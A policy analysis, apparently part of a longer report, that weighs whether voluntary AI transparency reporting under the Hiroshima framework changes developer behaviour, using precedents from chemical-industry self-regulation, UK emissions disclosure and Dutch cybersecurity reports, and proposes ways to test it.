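People who score companies usually hope to influence them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an academic scorecard for AI developers, describes such an index as one of the "mechanisms used to shape AI companies". An older scorecard, which rates technology and telecommunications firms on users' rights, offers some support for this. Wang and colleagues cite interviews about it with 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, which showed that it had given campaigners clear and newsworthy information.

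The record in AI is mixed. Zhu notes that the transparency index showed an improvement at first and then a decline. Companies can also stop co-operating. xAI answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for earlier editions but not for the latest one. Outside pressure probably works best when it is sustained and the company has something to lose. Campaigners and customers can use the Hiroshima reports to apply such pressure, but there is no published case of anyone using one to get a company to change what it does.

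### Evidence from other industries

#### Responsible Care

The chemical industry has the most relevant precedent for a voluntary scheme. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the main American trade association for chemical makers launched a programme called Responsible Care. Its members promised to follow principles and management practices on pollution and safety. In the early years, outside checks were not compulsory, and members faced no real penalty for breaking their promise.

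*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other American chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Its data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a government register to which plants above a certain size must report their releases of listed chemicals, whether or not their owners belong to the programme. The study found no evidence that membership had sped up improvement, and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that such programmes are hard to keep effective without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little of the work. The association later added independent certification.

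Like the Hiroshima code, Responsible Care relied on broad promises and self-assessment, with almost no sanctions. The Hiroshima framework has two advantages. Each company's report is public under its own name, which makes it harder for a company to go unnoticed within the group. Companies also choose individually to report, whereas Responsible Care came with membership of the trade association, so some chemical firms may have joined the programme without much interest in it.

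King and Lenox could detect the failure because the Toxics Release Inventory gave them figures for members and non-members that did not depend on the programme. AI has no equivalent. The nearest thing may be the incident reports that developers send to regulators in the EU and California, but these are confidential. If the Hiroshima framework failed in the same way, outside researchers would have little chance of noticing.

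#### Carbon emissions in the United Kingdom

The best evidence that reporting can change conduct comes from greenhouse gas emissions. Since 2013, the United Kingdom has required its listed companies to publish their emissions in their annual reports. Downar and colleagues (2021) compared these companies with similar firms elsewhere in Europe, before and after the rule. They found that the British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the other firms, the figure *Unmitigated?* cites, with no noticeable drop in profit margins.

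The emissions data came from the EU's carbon trading system, which covered plants in both groups throughout. Plant-level figures were already public, so the new rule mostly put these figures where investors and directors would see them. Some Hiroshima reports likewise gather information that a company has already published elsewhere, and the British result suggests that this can be worth doing.

The British rule was mandatory, so companies with bad figures had to report them, and readers could compare every listed firm. Neither is true of a voluntary scheme, so the study is not evidence that voluntary reporting changes what companies do.

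The other difference is that carbon emissions have a common unit and AI safety practice does not. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same whether it comes from a cement works or a power station, so a company can add up its emissions and set a target. A red-teaming result, by contrast, depends on how skilled the attackers were. A developer could even improve its figure by choosing easier attacks, without making the model any safer.

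Some safety practices are easier to measure. Anyone can count the days between a model's release and the publication of its safety tests, or measure the share of a service's images that carry a record of their origin. If a developer's agent broke into someone else's system, regulators could measure how long the developer took to warn the owner. These figures would cover only a small part of what makes a model safe, but they would be harder to dispute than a paragraph about "robust testing".

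#### Cybersecurity in Dutch annual reports

Boggini (2026), in *From Compliance to Disclosure*, asks whether new rules improve companies' practice or only their paperwork, which is also the central question for AI. The study compares what 67 companies on the Amsterdam stock exchange wrote about cybersecurity and their suppliers before and after 2022, when the EU adopted NIS2, a law covering important sectors such as energy and transport, and DORA, a law covering finance. The accompanying dataset, Boggini's *Cybersecurity Disclosure in Dutch Annual Reports* (2026), covers 2020 to 2024 and sorts the disclosures by type of security control. Ahold Delhaize, a Dutch supermarket group also listed in Amsterdam, funded the research.

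The approach assumes that when a company changes its practice, its later annual reports will reflect the change. This is reasonable, but a change in the reports does not necessarily mean that practice has changed. A company can add three pages about cybersecurity because its lawyers have read the new law, without changing any of its security practices. Boggini cautiously writes that a change in disclosure "might be a signal" of a shift inside the company.

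DORA began to apply only in January 2025, and the Netherlands missed the October 2024 deadline for putting NIS2 into national law. Any change in the reports up to 2024 would therefore mostly reflect companies preparing for the rules.

Like the UK emissions study, this one covers a mandatory law, so it can't show what a voluntary scheme would do. Its method is still a useful warning for anyone studying the Hiroshima reports. The OECD will soon be able to compare two years of answers to version 2.0. More ticked boxes in 2027 might mean that companies had improved their practices, or equally that they had read one another's reports and learned which boxes to tick.

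### How to test the Hiroshima reports

Researchers could reasonably test whether reporting changes company behaviour, even without access to internal records. They could pick a few practices that leave dated public records, such as rewards for people who report flaws, and note when each company introduced them. They could then compare the companies that filed in 2026 with those that had pledged to file but did not. This is fairer than a comparison with companies that never showed interest, though the companies that kept their pledge may still be better organised than those that didn't.

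The large developers would be the hardest to study because the EU's and California's laws began to apply in the same period. If OpenAI or Google improved its practices, those laws would be at least as likely a cause as the questionnaire. Zhu's figures also give reason for caution about the effect of new laws. Developers left 60% of changes unidentified in three revisions before California's law took effect, and 67% in five revisions afterwards.

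The effect of reporting would be easier to isolate among smaller companies that these laws barely affect. But only 35 organisations have filed under version 2.0 so far, so a study of them could detect only a large effect. Results from smaller companies would also provide little evidence about the developers whose models pose the greatest risks.
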